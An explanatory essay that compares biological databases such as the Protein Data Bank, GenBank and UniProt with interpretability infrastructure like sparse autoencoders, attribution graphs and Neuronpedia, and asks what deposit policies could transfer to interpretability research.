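# What community biological databases teach about building shared interpretability infrastructure

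## What is a community database, and what are the features and circuits that one might store?

A community database is a shared, usually free collection of research data that researchers in a field contribute to and rely on. In biology, the Protein Data Bank stores the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and now holds more than 260,000, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*. Other databases hold DNA sequences, the functions of genes, or what biologists know about a single species. Biologists often reserve the term "community database" for the single-species kind (Leonelli, 2012, *When Humans Are the Exception*), but the wider sense is more useful for comparing biology with another field.

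Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how neural networks, the programs behind today's AI models, compute their outputs. They now produce many results that other people could reuse, including features and circuits. A *feature* is a direction or pattern in a model's internal activity that researchers take to represent something. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. Whether people can store and share features and circuits the way biologists share protein structures depends first on what kind of things they are.

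### Archives and knowledgebases

Biologists run two sorts of database, and haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has an entry in each.

An *archive* stores data as the researchers who produced them submitted them. One example is the Protein Data Bank, which holds Fermi and Perutz's *The Crystal Structure of Human Deoxyhaemoglobin at 1.74 Angstroms Resolution* (1984) under the permanent identifier, or *accession number*, 4HHB. The entry contains the positions of the atoms in human haemoglobin without its oxygen, which the researchers worked out from the way a crystal of the protein scattered X-rays. The website of RCSB PDB, the archive's American centre, also lists an R-value of 0.135 for the entry, a measure of how far the atomic model disagrees with the X-ray measurements. The site labels this number "Depositor" because the researchers supplied it themselves. The archive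 has since added a validation report, and the record, last modified in 2024, is now at version 4.3, but the structure is still Fermi and Perutz's.

GenBank, the American archive of DNA sequences, works in much the same way. Someone who sequences a virus submits the sequence and gets a number back. Arataki, one of the bacteria-infecting viruses in *Complete Genome Sequences of Eleven Cluster DJ Gordonia rubripertincta Bacteriophages*, has the number PV915802. GenBank shares its data with a European and a Japanese archive. *DDBJ update in 2024*, a paper from the Japanese archive, puts the joint collection at about 4.6 billion sequences.

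Unlike an archive, a *knowledgebase* has staff who build its entries by summarising and interpreting many sources. The standard example is UniProt, which covers protein sequences and functions. Its entry *P69905 · HBA_HUMAN* describes the alpha chain of haemoglobin, which is 142 amino acids long and helps carry oxygen from the lungs to the tissues. The entry also states that a fragment called hemopressin blocks a cannabinoid receptor, and gives the identifier of the paper that supports this claim. UniProt still depends on archives, and the sources it lists for this entry include sequences that researchers submitted directly to the DNA archives in 1998.

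The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds many such resources, makes the same distinction in *Biomedical Data Repositories and Knowledgebases*, though it calls an archive a "repository". Curating an archive is mostly quality control, while curating a knowledgebase has traditionally taken a lot of human work. One organisation can run both. UniProt, for example, also keeps an archive of protein sequences called UniParc. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* explains that UniParc preserves links to records even after they have been removed from the main knowledgebase.

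*Curation* means selecting, checking, describing and correcting database entries, and a curator is someone who does this for a living. Typical curators are biologists with PhDs, often with laboratory experience, according to the International Society for Biocuration's *Biocuration* (2018). "We read papers, try to understand the science," one curator told Davies (2025), for *Working in biocuration*. Curators write to authors when a paper is unclear, work out exactly which gene or strain it refers to, and try to settle on the best current view when sources conflict.

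Much of this work concerns *model organisms*, species such as the fruit fly, the mouse, the zebrafish and a small weed called thale cress, which biologists study intensively so that the results can serve as a reference for other species. Leonelli argues that free access to the accumulated knowledge has become part of what makes a species a model organism. (AI safety researchers have borrowed the phrase for a model deliberately trained to misbehave.) FlyBase is the knowledgebase for the fruit fly, and its basic entry is a report on one gene. Curators fill these reports with *annotations*, statements about what the gene is or does. For *Comprehensive annotation of the enzymes of Drosophila melanogaster*, curators reviewed the literature on the fly's enzymes, made more than 5,000 changes to existing annotations, and ended with 3,708 verified enzyme genes. In *A new experimental evidence-weighted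 signaling pathway resource in FlyBase*, Attrill, Antonazzo and colleagues (2024) did something similar for 17 signalling pathways, the chains of molecules by which cells pass on messages, using only experimental evidence and recording how much there was for each gene.

### Why single neurons mislead

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. The numbers at each stage are the model's *activations*, and a neuron is one position in the list. The obvious way to catalogue a model would be neuron by neuron, as FlyBase goes gene by gene.

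Single neurons make poor database entries. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes how early studies of single neurons ran into *polysemanticity*, where the same neuron is active for several kinds of input with nothing obvious in common. The entry for such a neuron would be a list of unrelated items.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. A layer with a thousand neurons has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If a model uses those extra directions, it can represent more features than it has neurons, though the features interfere with one another somewhat. Each feature is then spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues,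 2026), notes that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also occur in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the activations x from one place in the model and rewrites them as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. There are two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

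z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z + b_dec

In the encoder, W_enc is a matrix of learned numbers, b_enc is a list of learned offsets, and f is a function that turns small or negative values into zero, so most entries of z are zero. Each numbered entry of z is a *latent*. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in the model's activity. The decoder adds up the active latents' directions, each scaled by its latent's value in z, to produce the reconstruction, x′. An SAE's *dictionary* is the full list of features it has learned, and is normally much longer than x. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) uses an example dictionary with 16,384 latents.

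Training adjusts the learned numbers to make this quantity small, on average, over a very large set of activations:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity in z, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. With λ at zero, the SAE can be very accurate while using many latents at once, which leaves the features roughly as mixed together as before. If λ is too high, the SAE discards real content. Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents, but that count is flat almost everywhere and so provides no useful gradient for training. They penalise the sum of the latents' sizes instead. They also usually fix every direction in the dictionary at length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the entries of z and lengthening the directions to compensate.

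In a toy example of the arithmetic, a layer has three neurons and its dictionary has five latents. The model is processing a French contract, and the layer's activations are x = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0). Every offset in b_enc is −0.1, and b_dec is zero. The function f keeps positive numbers and turns the rest into zero, and the encoder and decoder use the same five directions.

| Latent | Direction | W_enc x | W_enc x + b_enc | z |
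|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.9 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 4 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.16 | −0.26 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | −0.08 | −0.18 | 0 |

Two of the five latents are active. The decoder gives x′ = 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.14, 1.52, 0.90). Each entry is slightly smaller than in x, a known side effect of this kind of penalty. The squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² + 0.10² = 0.02. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28 and the loss is 0.30. Switching latent 3 off would reduce the penalty to 0.19 but raise the error to 1.01, for a loss of 1.20, so keeping it on gives a lower loss. If λ is above 1.1, switching it off gives a lower loss.

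Suppose someone then found that latent 1 is active on French text and latent 3 on legal language. They could now interpret the three numbers in x as a strong signal for French and a signal for legal language. They could not have identified the legal language from the third neuron alone, since it takes part in latents 3, 4 and 5.

Real SAEs vary in their details. A Top-k SAE, for example, has no penalty and instead keeps only the k largest entries of z. A latent is a numbered slot and may not have a meaning. Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned SAE, as many as 10 to 50 per cent of the latents are dead, meaning they are never or almost never active. They reserve the word "feature" for something that predicts a concept and also affects the model's behaviour when researchers intervene on it, and many latents do not meet that definition.

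To find out what a latent represents, researchers usually collect the passages of text that activate it most and prompt a language model to describe what they have in common. This description is called an *automated explanation*. Writing every explanation by hand seems impractical when a dictionary has thousands of latents. But the passages only show what activates the latent. Sharkey and colleagues treat its effect on the model's later computation as a separate problem, and an explanation that correctly describes what activates a latent could easily be wrong about that effect.

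### From latents to circuits

A *transcoder* has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it describes a step between two points in a model rather than the activity at one point. It learns to predict a model component's output from its input. The component is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block in each layer that transforms the activity at each word separately.

Researchers can use parts like these to look for a *circuit*, a set of connected components or features that carries out a particular behaviour. A well-known small circuit handles repetition. Given the sequence A B C A B, many language models predict C, partly because two attention heads (the components that move information between words) work together to look up what followed the earlier B and copy it. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable it and check that the behaviour gets worse, or they run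 it with everything outside it fed from a different input and check that the behaviour survives. Small circuits that pass both tests are rare. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced one output. To make one, researchers replace the model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to every later layer. They then run a prompt and draw an arrow wherever one active latent contributed directly to another. The strength of the arrow is the first latent's activity multiplied by how well the direction it adds lines up with the direction that activates the second, summed over the layers in between. The substitute model does not reliably match the original on its own. In one test on an 18-layer model with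 its MLPs fully replaced, the substitute's top prediction agreed with the original's on only about half of the prompts. To bring the two closer, the method copies the attention patterns from the original run and adds a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoders missed. An attribution graph directly describes the substitute, so it is evidence about the original model only as far as the two agree.

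### Which of these are data?

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. The parts belong in an archive, while the descriptions and their test results belong in a knowledgebase.

The weights of a dictionary are a file of numbers, so a researcher could deposit them as data, with an accession number and a record of the training settings, much as Fermi and Perutz deposited the atomic positions in 4HHB. Those positions are also a model fitted to measurements, and an SAE's reconstruction error serves roughly the same purpose as the R-value.

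Activations are data too, but an archive might not need to keep many of them, because anyone with the same text can recompute them if the model has open weights (published parameters). Dictionaries take more computing to remake. Barez and colleagues cite about 3,844 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for one set of cross-layer transcoders for a nine-billion-parameter model. An attribution graph also belongs in an archive if it is the raw output and comes with its prompt, model and dictionary.

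Labels are annotations, meaning claims that someone may later have to correct. "Active on legal language" is a claim about a latent, just as "oxygen transport" is a claim about haemoglobin. Saying that certain components are the model's circuit for some task is also an annotation. Attribution graphs can start as data and become partly annotation, because many are too big to read, so researchers prune them and group the nodes based on their judgement of what matters. A careful database would keep both the original graph and the simplified one.

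Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, shows data and labels side by side, which is convenient but makes it easy to forget that they have different standing. UniProt also mixes entries of different standing, but it marks which are which. Curators have reviewed the entries in one part of its knowledgebase, Swiss-Prot, while software has annotated those in the other, TrEMBL. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* describes how users can trace a statement in either part to a paper, a rule for transferring annotations, or the algorithm that generated it. Under UniProt's division, nearly all automated explanations of latents would belong in TrEMBL.

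The comparison with biology is weakest for the archive. Haemoglobin existed before anyone crystallised it, and a second laboratory that repeats the work should find nearly the same structure. But two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn substantially different dictionaries. An archive can easily store both dictionaries, though it is much less clear what a curator should write about a given latent.

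## What shared collections of features and circuits exist today?

Researchers have catalogued tens of millions of latents. They publish many of the dictionaries of latents on Hugging Face, a company website for sharing model files and datasets. They browse and label the latents on Neuronpedia, which is the closest thing interpretability has to a community database.

### How Neuronpedia began

OpenAI had tried something similar in 2020 with Microscope, a website of images showing what neurons in image-recognition models respond to. Neuronpedia also started as a reference for neurons, in its case the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in the summer of 2023.

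Lin soon turned the reference into a game. Players explained neurons in a pixel-art role-playing world with leaderboards and an item shop, and a language model scored their explanations. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. This suggests that amateurs could compete with a leading model of the time, at least when another model did the scoring. But 10,000 explanations would not cover even GPT-2 Small, which has 36,864 MLP neurons, and Lin decided that the game served too narrow a research question.

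In early 2024 Lin closed the game and began hosting SAEs and tools for other researchers. The researcher Joseph Bloom set the direction for this work. In March 2025 Lin published Neuronpedia's code and more than four terabytes of data. Anyone can now run a private copy and load their own dictionaries into it.

### What Neuronpedia holds now

Neuronpedia's home page advertises more than five terabytes of data and a search over 50 million latents and vectors. (A vector here is a direction in a model's activity, which need not come from an SAE.) The search figure is lower than other published counts. Lin counted over 60 million latents, features and concepts in March 2025. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, January 2026) reports more than 64 million latents for Google's Gemma 3 models alone. Either the 50 million is out of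 date or the search covers only part of the collection.

The contributors include Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University. Individuals also contribute a lot. David Chanin, for example, has supplied SAEs for models in the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 families. Anthropic has contributed methods and tools, but Claude is not among the 40 models listed on the home page.

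Neuronpedia added two kinds of record in 2026. Its *Introduction* lists 36,000 attention heads from 37 models, as well as "natural language autoencoders", which translate a model's activations into English. In November of that year, the site also returned to its original subject, neurons, and published 8.6 million MLP neurons with what Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes as 1.3 million community explanations.

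The task of biology's archives has changed less. The Protein Data Bank still stores the positions of atoms, as it did in 1971, while Lin recalls that Neuronpedia's database structure was changing "significantly from week to week" before the code became public. Such frequent changes were probably the right choice for a young field, but they make it hard to promise that a record will look the same in ten years.

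### One latent's page

Latent 20156 belongs to a dictionary for layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters. Neuronpedia's page for it includes the following fields, where a *token* is a word or piece of a word and *logits* are the scores a model gives each possible next token.

| Field | Content for this latent | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | gemma-2-9b-it, 9-gemmascope-res-131k, 20156 | The model, the dictionary and the latent's number |
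| Explanations | "dashboard"; "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" | Two automated explanations, with the method and language model behind each |
| Configuration | 131,072 latents; layer 9; a path to the weights | Which dictionary this is and where to get it |
| Text sample | 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens | The text used to build the page |
| Positive logits | "Dashboard" 2.17, "DASH" 1.20 | Tokens the latent makes more likely |
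| Negative logits | "EconPapers" −0.35, "wine" −0.32 | Tokens the latent makes less likely |
| Activation density | 0.003% | How often the latent is active |
| Lists and comments | None | What users have added |

The positive logits are nearly all forms of the word "dashboard". The negative ones are much weaker and have nothing obvious in common, so they are probably noise. If the density comes from the same text sample, the latent was active on only about a hundred of 3.1 million tokens.

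The two explanations differ slightly, since one is about dashboards in code and the other is just the word. The shorter one probably dates from November 2025, when Neuronpedia relabelled many Gemma Scope latents, including some in this dictionary, with a new method (described in Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*). The older explanation remains beside it. The method has its own page, which links to the exact version of the code that produced the explanation. UniProt documents its computer-made annotations in a similar way.

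Users can vote on explanations, write their own, leave comments and collect latents into lists. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that they can also type in new text to see whether the latent becomes active. Biological databases have no real equivalent to this test. A user who doubts the label "dashboard" can test it in a few seconds, but checking UniProt's entry for haemoglobin takes at least a literature search, and perhaps an experiment. If Neuronpedia stopped running the models, exported copies of the labels would survive, but users could no longer test them on the site.

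### One attribution graph

The main public tool for circuits is circuit-tracer, a free library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed as fellows at Anthropic. It came out in May 2025 with a Neuronpedia interface for people who don't want to write code (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the *circuit-tracer* library on the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The user names a model and a set of transcoders, and the library loads them from Hugging Face. It runs the prompt and selects the most likely next tokens, stopping at ten tokens or 95 per cent of the total probability, whichever comes first. It then builds an attribution graph, with error nodes for whatever the transcoders missed.

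Next, the library prunes the graph, keeping the share of total influence the user chooses. A person then clicks on features to see what activates them, labels them, pins the important ones and combines similar ones into groups called supernodes. In the published Dallas graph, the supernode labelled "Texas" contains six features.

Hanna and colleagues then tested whether the Texas step mattered by multiplying the Texas features' activations by −4 and raising some California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30 per cent. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes a similar test on Neuronpedia, which suppressed the Texas supernode without adding California. The model then produced "Albany", which is still a state capital, but of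 New York. These interventions are large, but they are good evidence that the model uses a Texas step. They do not show that this is the only route, and Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen also report paths in Gemma 2 that go straight from Dallas to Austin.

In circuit-tracer's own interface, the page's URL contains the whole annotated circuit, including the pins, groups and labels. This makes a circuit very easy to share, but it also means that the result of hours of interpretation can end up in a link in a chat message.

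People who make graphs elsewhere can upload them to Neuronpedia as files. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* requires only four pieces of descriptive information: a short name, the model, the prompt, and the prompt's tokens. The creator, software version, pruning settings and source of the transcoders are optional. A graph can therefore pass the format check with no record of which transcoders its features come from, and without that record readers can't tell what "feature 15589 in layer 20" refers to. Researchers may also keep the feature descriptions on their own server, and readers lose access to them if the server goes down.

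Neuronpedia now shows quality scores beneath each graph. One of them, the replacement score, measures how much of the influence on the output comes from the input tokens rather than from error nodes. It is a rough counterpart to the R-value on a protein structure, because it indicates how far to trust the substitute model.

### Are thousands of graphs a collection of circuits?

By August 2025, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. That month, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, published a report, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. Four teams had divided up the work of building and comparing eleven types of transcoder, and Lin thought any one of them would have taken longer alone.

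In the report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe several groups using open-weight models to reproduce many of Anthropic's original findings. Goodfire, for instance, studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Goodfire found some features that promote larger numbers only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and others that do so whatever the input.

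The report also describes what the graphs leave out. Each one covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, whereas the graphs break this computation up into a lookup table. Sometimes error nodes are so prevalent that nobody can trace the circuit.

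Each of the 7,000 graphs records a single run of a model, and many may be unread. They are closer to raw measurements than to a catalogue of circuits. Hanna and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs from many prompts into one account of how a model does a task.

### Who supplies the dictionaries, software and computing?

Much of the material comes from Google DeepMind. *Gemma Scope* (2024) introduced a large set of SAEs for Gemma 2, plus one set of transcoders for the two-billion-parameter model. The transcoders harmed the model's predictions more than comparable SAEs did, but they were public, and circuit-tracer used them for its first Gemma graphs the following year. *Gemma Scope 2* covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a basic and an instruction-following version. It has SAEs at three places in every layer, transcoders for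 every layer, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest sizes.

Eighteen of the 40 models on Neuronpedia's home page are Gemma models, and Gemma seems to be becoming a model organism in the biologists' sense. Unlike the fruit fly, however, Gemma gets a new version every year or so. Neuronpedia already has SAEs for Gemma 4, and what researchers learned about latents in Gemma 2 does not automatically carry over to it.

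SAELens is a library for training and using SAEs, run by Decode Research, with Chanin leading development. It lets users load a published dictionary by name, among other things. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows why this helps. For Gemma Scope's SAEs, the researchers could load the "canonical" versions, which have close to 100 latents active at once. The transcoders had no canonical version and SAELens could not yet load them, so the researchers chose a file for each layer by hand. In the first eleven layers, their choices averaged from 70 to 115 active latents. Another team could reasonably choose different files and still describe its results as being on "Gemma Scope transcoders".

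To make new transcoders work with circuit-tracer, a researcher uploads the weights to Hugging Face, along with a short file listing where in the model the transcoders read and write. The researcher also uploads the examples that activate each feature, in Neuronpedia's format.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs open-weight models on its own servers so that researchers without enough hardware can examine and alter the models' activity remotely. It also created NNsight, a library for doing this. By January 2026, circuit-tracer could use NNsight to make graphs for any model in Hugging Face's standard library if the user wrote a simple mapping of the model's parts.

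### Which functions of a biological database are missing?

The archive is in better shape than the knowledgebase. Researchers can download dictionaries, find the settings for many of them, refer to a latent by a stable-looking identifier and copy all of Neuronpedia's public data. The gaps are mostly in what depositors must provide and what users can rely on. The identifier has no version number, unlike the Protein Data Bank's record for haemoglobin, which is at version 4.3. The owner of a Hugging Face repository can replace or delete its files. Some records are also incomplete: a Gemma Scope 2 latent's page gives the path to the weights but shows "No Configuration Found" where the other settings should be. To deposit an SAE on Neuronpedia, researchers fill out a short form and wait up to 72 hours for a reply, a process that Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs* calls "somewhat manual".

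A knowledgebase needs people to review its old entries, and there is little sign of anyone doing so. Two of the older SAE releases on Neuronpedia's home page still list "Under Peer Review" in place of the contributors' names. Presumably the researchers were anonymous during review, and nobody has filled in the names since. Users can object to a label by voting or commenting, but a latent's page has no mark like UniProt's to show whether a curator has reviewed the label or only software has produced it. The closest equivalent is a warning on a whole release. When Neuronpedia published a visualiser for an experimental OpenAI model in April 2026, it called the release a beta and told researchers to be careful with it.

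That same month Neuronpedia opened Interpretability Explorer, which does have editors. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes it as a crowdsourced map of tools, papers and replications, grouped by topic. Its entries are curated, but they are resources rather than latents or circuits. FlyBase has a page for each gene that brings together findings from many papers. By contrast, a reader who wants to learn how Gemma 2 works out state capitals has to find the graph, the circuit-tracer paper, the joint report and Lin's blog post separately, and then decide how well they agree.

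## What makes researchers deposit their data?

Researchers don't have to send anything to Neuronpedia. Those who train a dictionary can put it there, leave it on Hugging Face or keep it to themselves, and those who upload an attribution graph can leave out most of the details. Two of biology's largest archives, the Protein Data Bank and GenBank, began with just as little power to make researchers deposit their data. Both eventually got most of it, in somewhat different ways.

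### How crystallographers made deposit compulsory

In the 1960s, getting a copy of a colleague's protein structure required a stack of punched cards, one for each atom. Myoglobin, a small protein that stores oxygen in muscle, needed more than a thousand cards. At a meeting in June 1971, the chemist Walter Hamilton offered to run a central collection at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, and the Protein Data Bank opened that year with seven structures.

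Deposit in the Protein Data Bank was voluntary. Berman, Vallat and Lawson (2020) report in *The data universe of structural biology* that Tom Koetzle took over after Hamilton died in 1973 and wrote to protein crystallographers to make sure they knew about the archive. Helen Berman, who helped to set up the archive, wrote in an earlier history, *The Protein Data Bank*, that whenever a paper reported a new structure, someone would write or telephone to ask for the coordinates, the positions of the atoms. This was feasible because the field was small enough for one person to know nearly everyone in it. By January 1976 the archive held 23 structures, and its staff had sent 375 data sets to 31 laboratories within a year.

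In the 1980s, personal appeals could not keep up with the number of new structures. Gene cloning, stronger X-ray sources and faster computers let crystallographers solve many more, and other biologists wanted to use them. Some crystallographers came to believe that anyone who published a structure should have to share its coordinates. Richard Dickerson wrote to colleagues and journals to argue for compulsory deposit, and Fred Richards circulated a petition that almost 200 colleagues signed. Several committees then spent years negotiating the terms, especially how soon the data should become public.

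The International Union of Crystallography's *Policy on Publication and the Deposition of Data from Crystallographic Studies* (1989) was a compromise. Anyone who published a structure was supposed to deposit the coordinates and the *structure factors*, the X-ray measurements behind them. The paper had to state that the data were in the Protein Data Bank. But authors could ask the archive to withhold the coordinates for up to one year after publication and the structure factors for up to four. The union reasoned that early results might be wrong in detail, and that researchers deserved a chance to finish analysing their own data. It set a limit because open-ended protection created "the risk that valuable data will be lost forever".

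The union could only urge other publishers to adopt the policy. Most major journals did, and the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, a US government funder, made its grants conditional on sharing structural data. In a November 1998 letter, *Deposition and release of macromolecular structural data*, the union's president and the chair of its commission on biological macromolecules wrote that few journals had required authors to deposit anything before the policy, and that almost all now required at least the coordinates.

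Depositing the measurements took much longer to become a requirement. The 1989 policy recommends depositing both, but Berman and colleagues describe the structure factors as optional, and many journals evidently treated them that way. The union called for a firm requirement in 2000 and enforced it in its own journals. The requirement became general only in 2008, when most depositors were already sending their measurements, so it mainly affected the rest.

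It is hard to say how much of the archive's growth came from the rules, since crystallographers were also solving more structures. Electron microscopy offers a better comparison. It has one archive for three-dimensional maps and another, opened in 2012, for the raw images behind them. Berman and colleagues report that only about 4 per cent of the maps deposited since then have accompanying raw images. Structural biologists have one of the strongest sharing habits in science, yet they rarely deposit these images, which they aren't required to share. The images are also very large, so the work of uploading them may partly explain the low figure.

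### Why experimenters resisted Dayhoff's *Atlas*

Margaret Dayhoff began collecting protein sequences several years before the Protein Data Bank existed. She and colleagues at the National Biomedical Research Foundation published the first *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure* in 1965. The book was printed from computer records and gave the sequences of about 70 proteins in just under 100 pages. Biochemists were happy to use it, but getting them to contribute was harder. Strasser (2010), in *Collecting, Comparing, and Computing Sequences*, attributes much of the difficulty to the terms on which Dayhoff collected sequences.

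The *Atlas* team asked readers for unpublished sequences and offered a copy of the book in return. But it also said it did not want to get involved in questions of "history or priority". Publishing a sequence in the *Atlas* would therefore not establish who had determined it first, and contributors gave up private results for very little credit.

Contributors may also have held back because Dayhoff's team was good at analysing other people's sequences. In 1966 Dayhoff and Richard Eck published evidence that the protein ferredoxin had evolved by duplication of a much shorter one. Dayhoff told a sponsor that the biochemists who had published its sequence had "missed the evolutionary implications entirely". Biochemists with an unpublished sequence could reasonably have kept it private until their own paper was out.

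The *Atlas* was also under copyright, so users could not redistribute it. This bothered experimenters, who expected results to be freely available once published. Strasser argues that Dayhoff's ideas about property and priority fitted the traditions of natural history, with its museums and herbariums, better than those of experimental science. In *The Experimenter's Museum*, Strasser (2011) also finds disputes about property and priority in the debates that led to GenBank.

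By then researchers were producing DNA sequences faster than anyone could track on paper, and NIH invited proposals for a database. *GenBank* (Goad, 1983) describes three major bids. One came from Dayhoff's group, and two came from Walter Goad's own group at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, with a different commercial partner in each. In 1982 NIH chose one of the Los Alamos bids.

Christian Burks, a biologist on the Los Alamos team, told Duke University student Fred Heller in a 2012 interview that he thought openness was a big factor in the decision, "maybe the prevailing factor". Los Alamos gave its collection to anyone who asked. Burks was on the winning side, and Los Alamos had other advantages, including a working DNA collection and some of the world's most powerful computers. But his explanation fits Strasser's account of why experimenters disliked the *Atlas*.

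The decisive issue was probably who controlled the data rather than whether users paid. Goad expected GenBank to need user fees too, and a commercial partner was attractive partly because it could collect them. But other organisations were free to redistribute GenBank's data, and by 1983 Dayhoff's own foundation was distributing GenBank to its customers.

### How GenBank got authors to submit

Openness helped Los Alamos win the contract, but it did not bring in enough data. At first the staff searched journals for DNA sequences and typed them in. They had underestimated the job, partly because many papers that contained sequences did not mention them in their titles. The printed sequences were also unreliable. Dayhoff had complained years earlier that almost every paper had at least one typographical error in its data.

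The world's stock of sequences was doubling every one to two years. By 1987, when GenBank's first five-year contract ended, a published sequence took roughly one and a half to two years to reach the database, but biologists who read about a new gene wanted to compare it with their own sequences that week.

For the second contract the staff asked for about ten times the resources, and got them. They also worked with journals, which began to require evidence that authors had submitted a sequence before they would publish the paper. An accession number was convenient evidence. Hallam Stevens notes in *Globalizing Genomics* that by February 1988 GenBank and its European and Japanese partners had agreed on accession numbers. This presumably made it easier for journals to accept a number from any of them.

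Burks told Heller that the journals did not want to enforce the requirement, but that just stating it was very effective. Authors encountered it when they most wanted something from the journal. If a journal demands blue ink, Burks said, "you tend to dot your I's with blue ink". Authors could ask GenBank to hold a sequence until the paper came out, and the staff then released it almost at once. The staff had mostly cleared the backlog by the end of the second contract.

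The money and the journals' rule arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Still, Burks argues convincingly that money alone would have failed. A database cannot double its staff every year or two, but every new sequencing laboratory can submit its own data.

The rule still missed some sequences. After the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) took over GenBank, specialist indexers looked for them in more than 325,000 articles a year from 3,400 journals, according to NCBI's *Release Notes For GenBank Release 83*. Some journals have since become much stricter. *Nucleic Acids Research* (NAR) requires authors to give editors and reviewers access to all their data and code when they submit a paper, and to list the accession numbers, under its *data deposition and standardization* policy.

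### Would the same pressures work in interpretability?

Journals can require authors to deposit their data because authors need to publish in them. Interpretability researchers often don't need a journal or a conference, since much of their work appears on preprint servers, company websites and forums such as LessWrong. They may never submit a paper to a conference, and if they do, other researchers may have been using the results for months by the time the conference accepts it. A conference rule requiring deposit would mostly affect students and academics, who need the publication for their careers.

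A funder's rule could cover more research, because a grant condition can apply to forum posts as well as papers. Crystallographers had both kinds of rule, and an international union that could spend years negotiating a policy and then speak for the field. Interpretability has no obvious equivalent, although the five organisations that wrote the 2025 report on circuits would be a reasonable group to start with.

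Researchers would probably ask for a delay before their data are released. In crystallography, the delay remained popular long after the policy had succeeded. In a 1998 poll by the journal *Nature Structural Biology*, 33 per cent of respondents opposed ending it for coordinates, and the union found crystallographers evenly split. The union's president and commission chair suggested that a complete database with some entries briefly withheld was arguably more valuable than an incomplete one. They recommended shortening the delays to six months for coordinates and one year for structure factors.

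A team that has spent thousands of compute hours on a set of transcoders has a similar claim to study them first. But a long delay would do more damage in interpretability, because models go out of date. After four years, few people may still want a dictionary for an old version of Gemma. GenBank's arrangement would suit the field better. Researchers would get an identifier immediately, and the archive would release the data when the paper or post appeared, or perhaps six months later if the researchers asked.

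If an archive held unreleased dictionaries, it would need to stop its own researchers from studying them first. This could easily become a practical problem, since Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, also takes part in research. Dayhoff's experience suggests that contributors care about what the collector does with their data.

A deposit rule may work even when submission isn't especially easy. The crystallographers' policy dates from 1989, but fully electronic submission to the Protein Data Bank came only in the 1990s. Convenience mattered more for GenBank because there were so many sequences. Goad's group planned to give authors software that would put sequences into GenBank's format, hoping more of them would submit directly.

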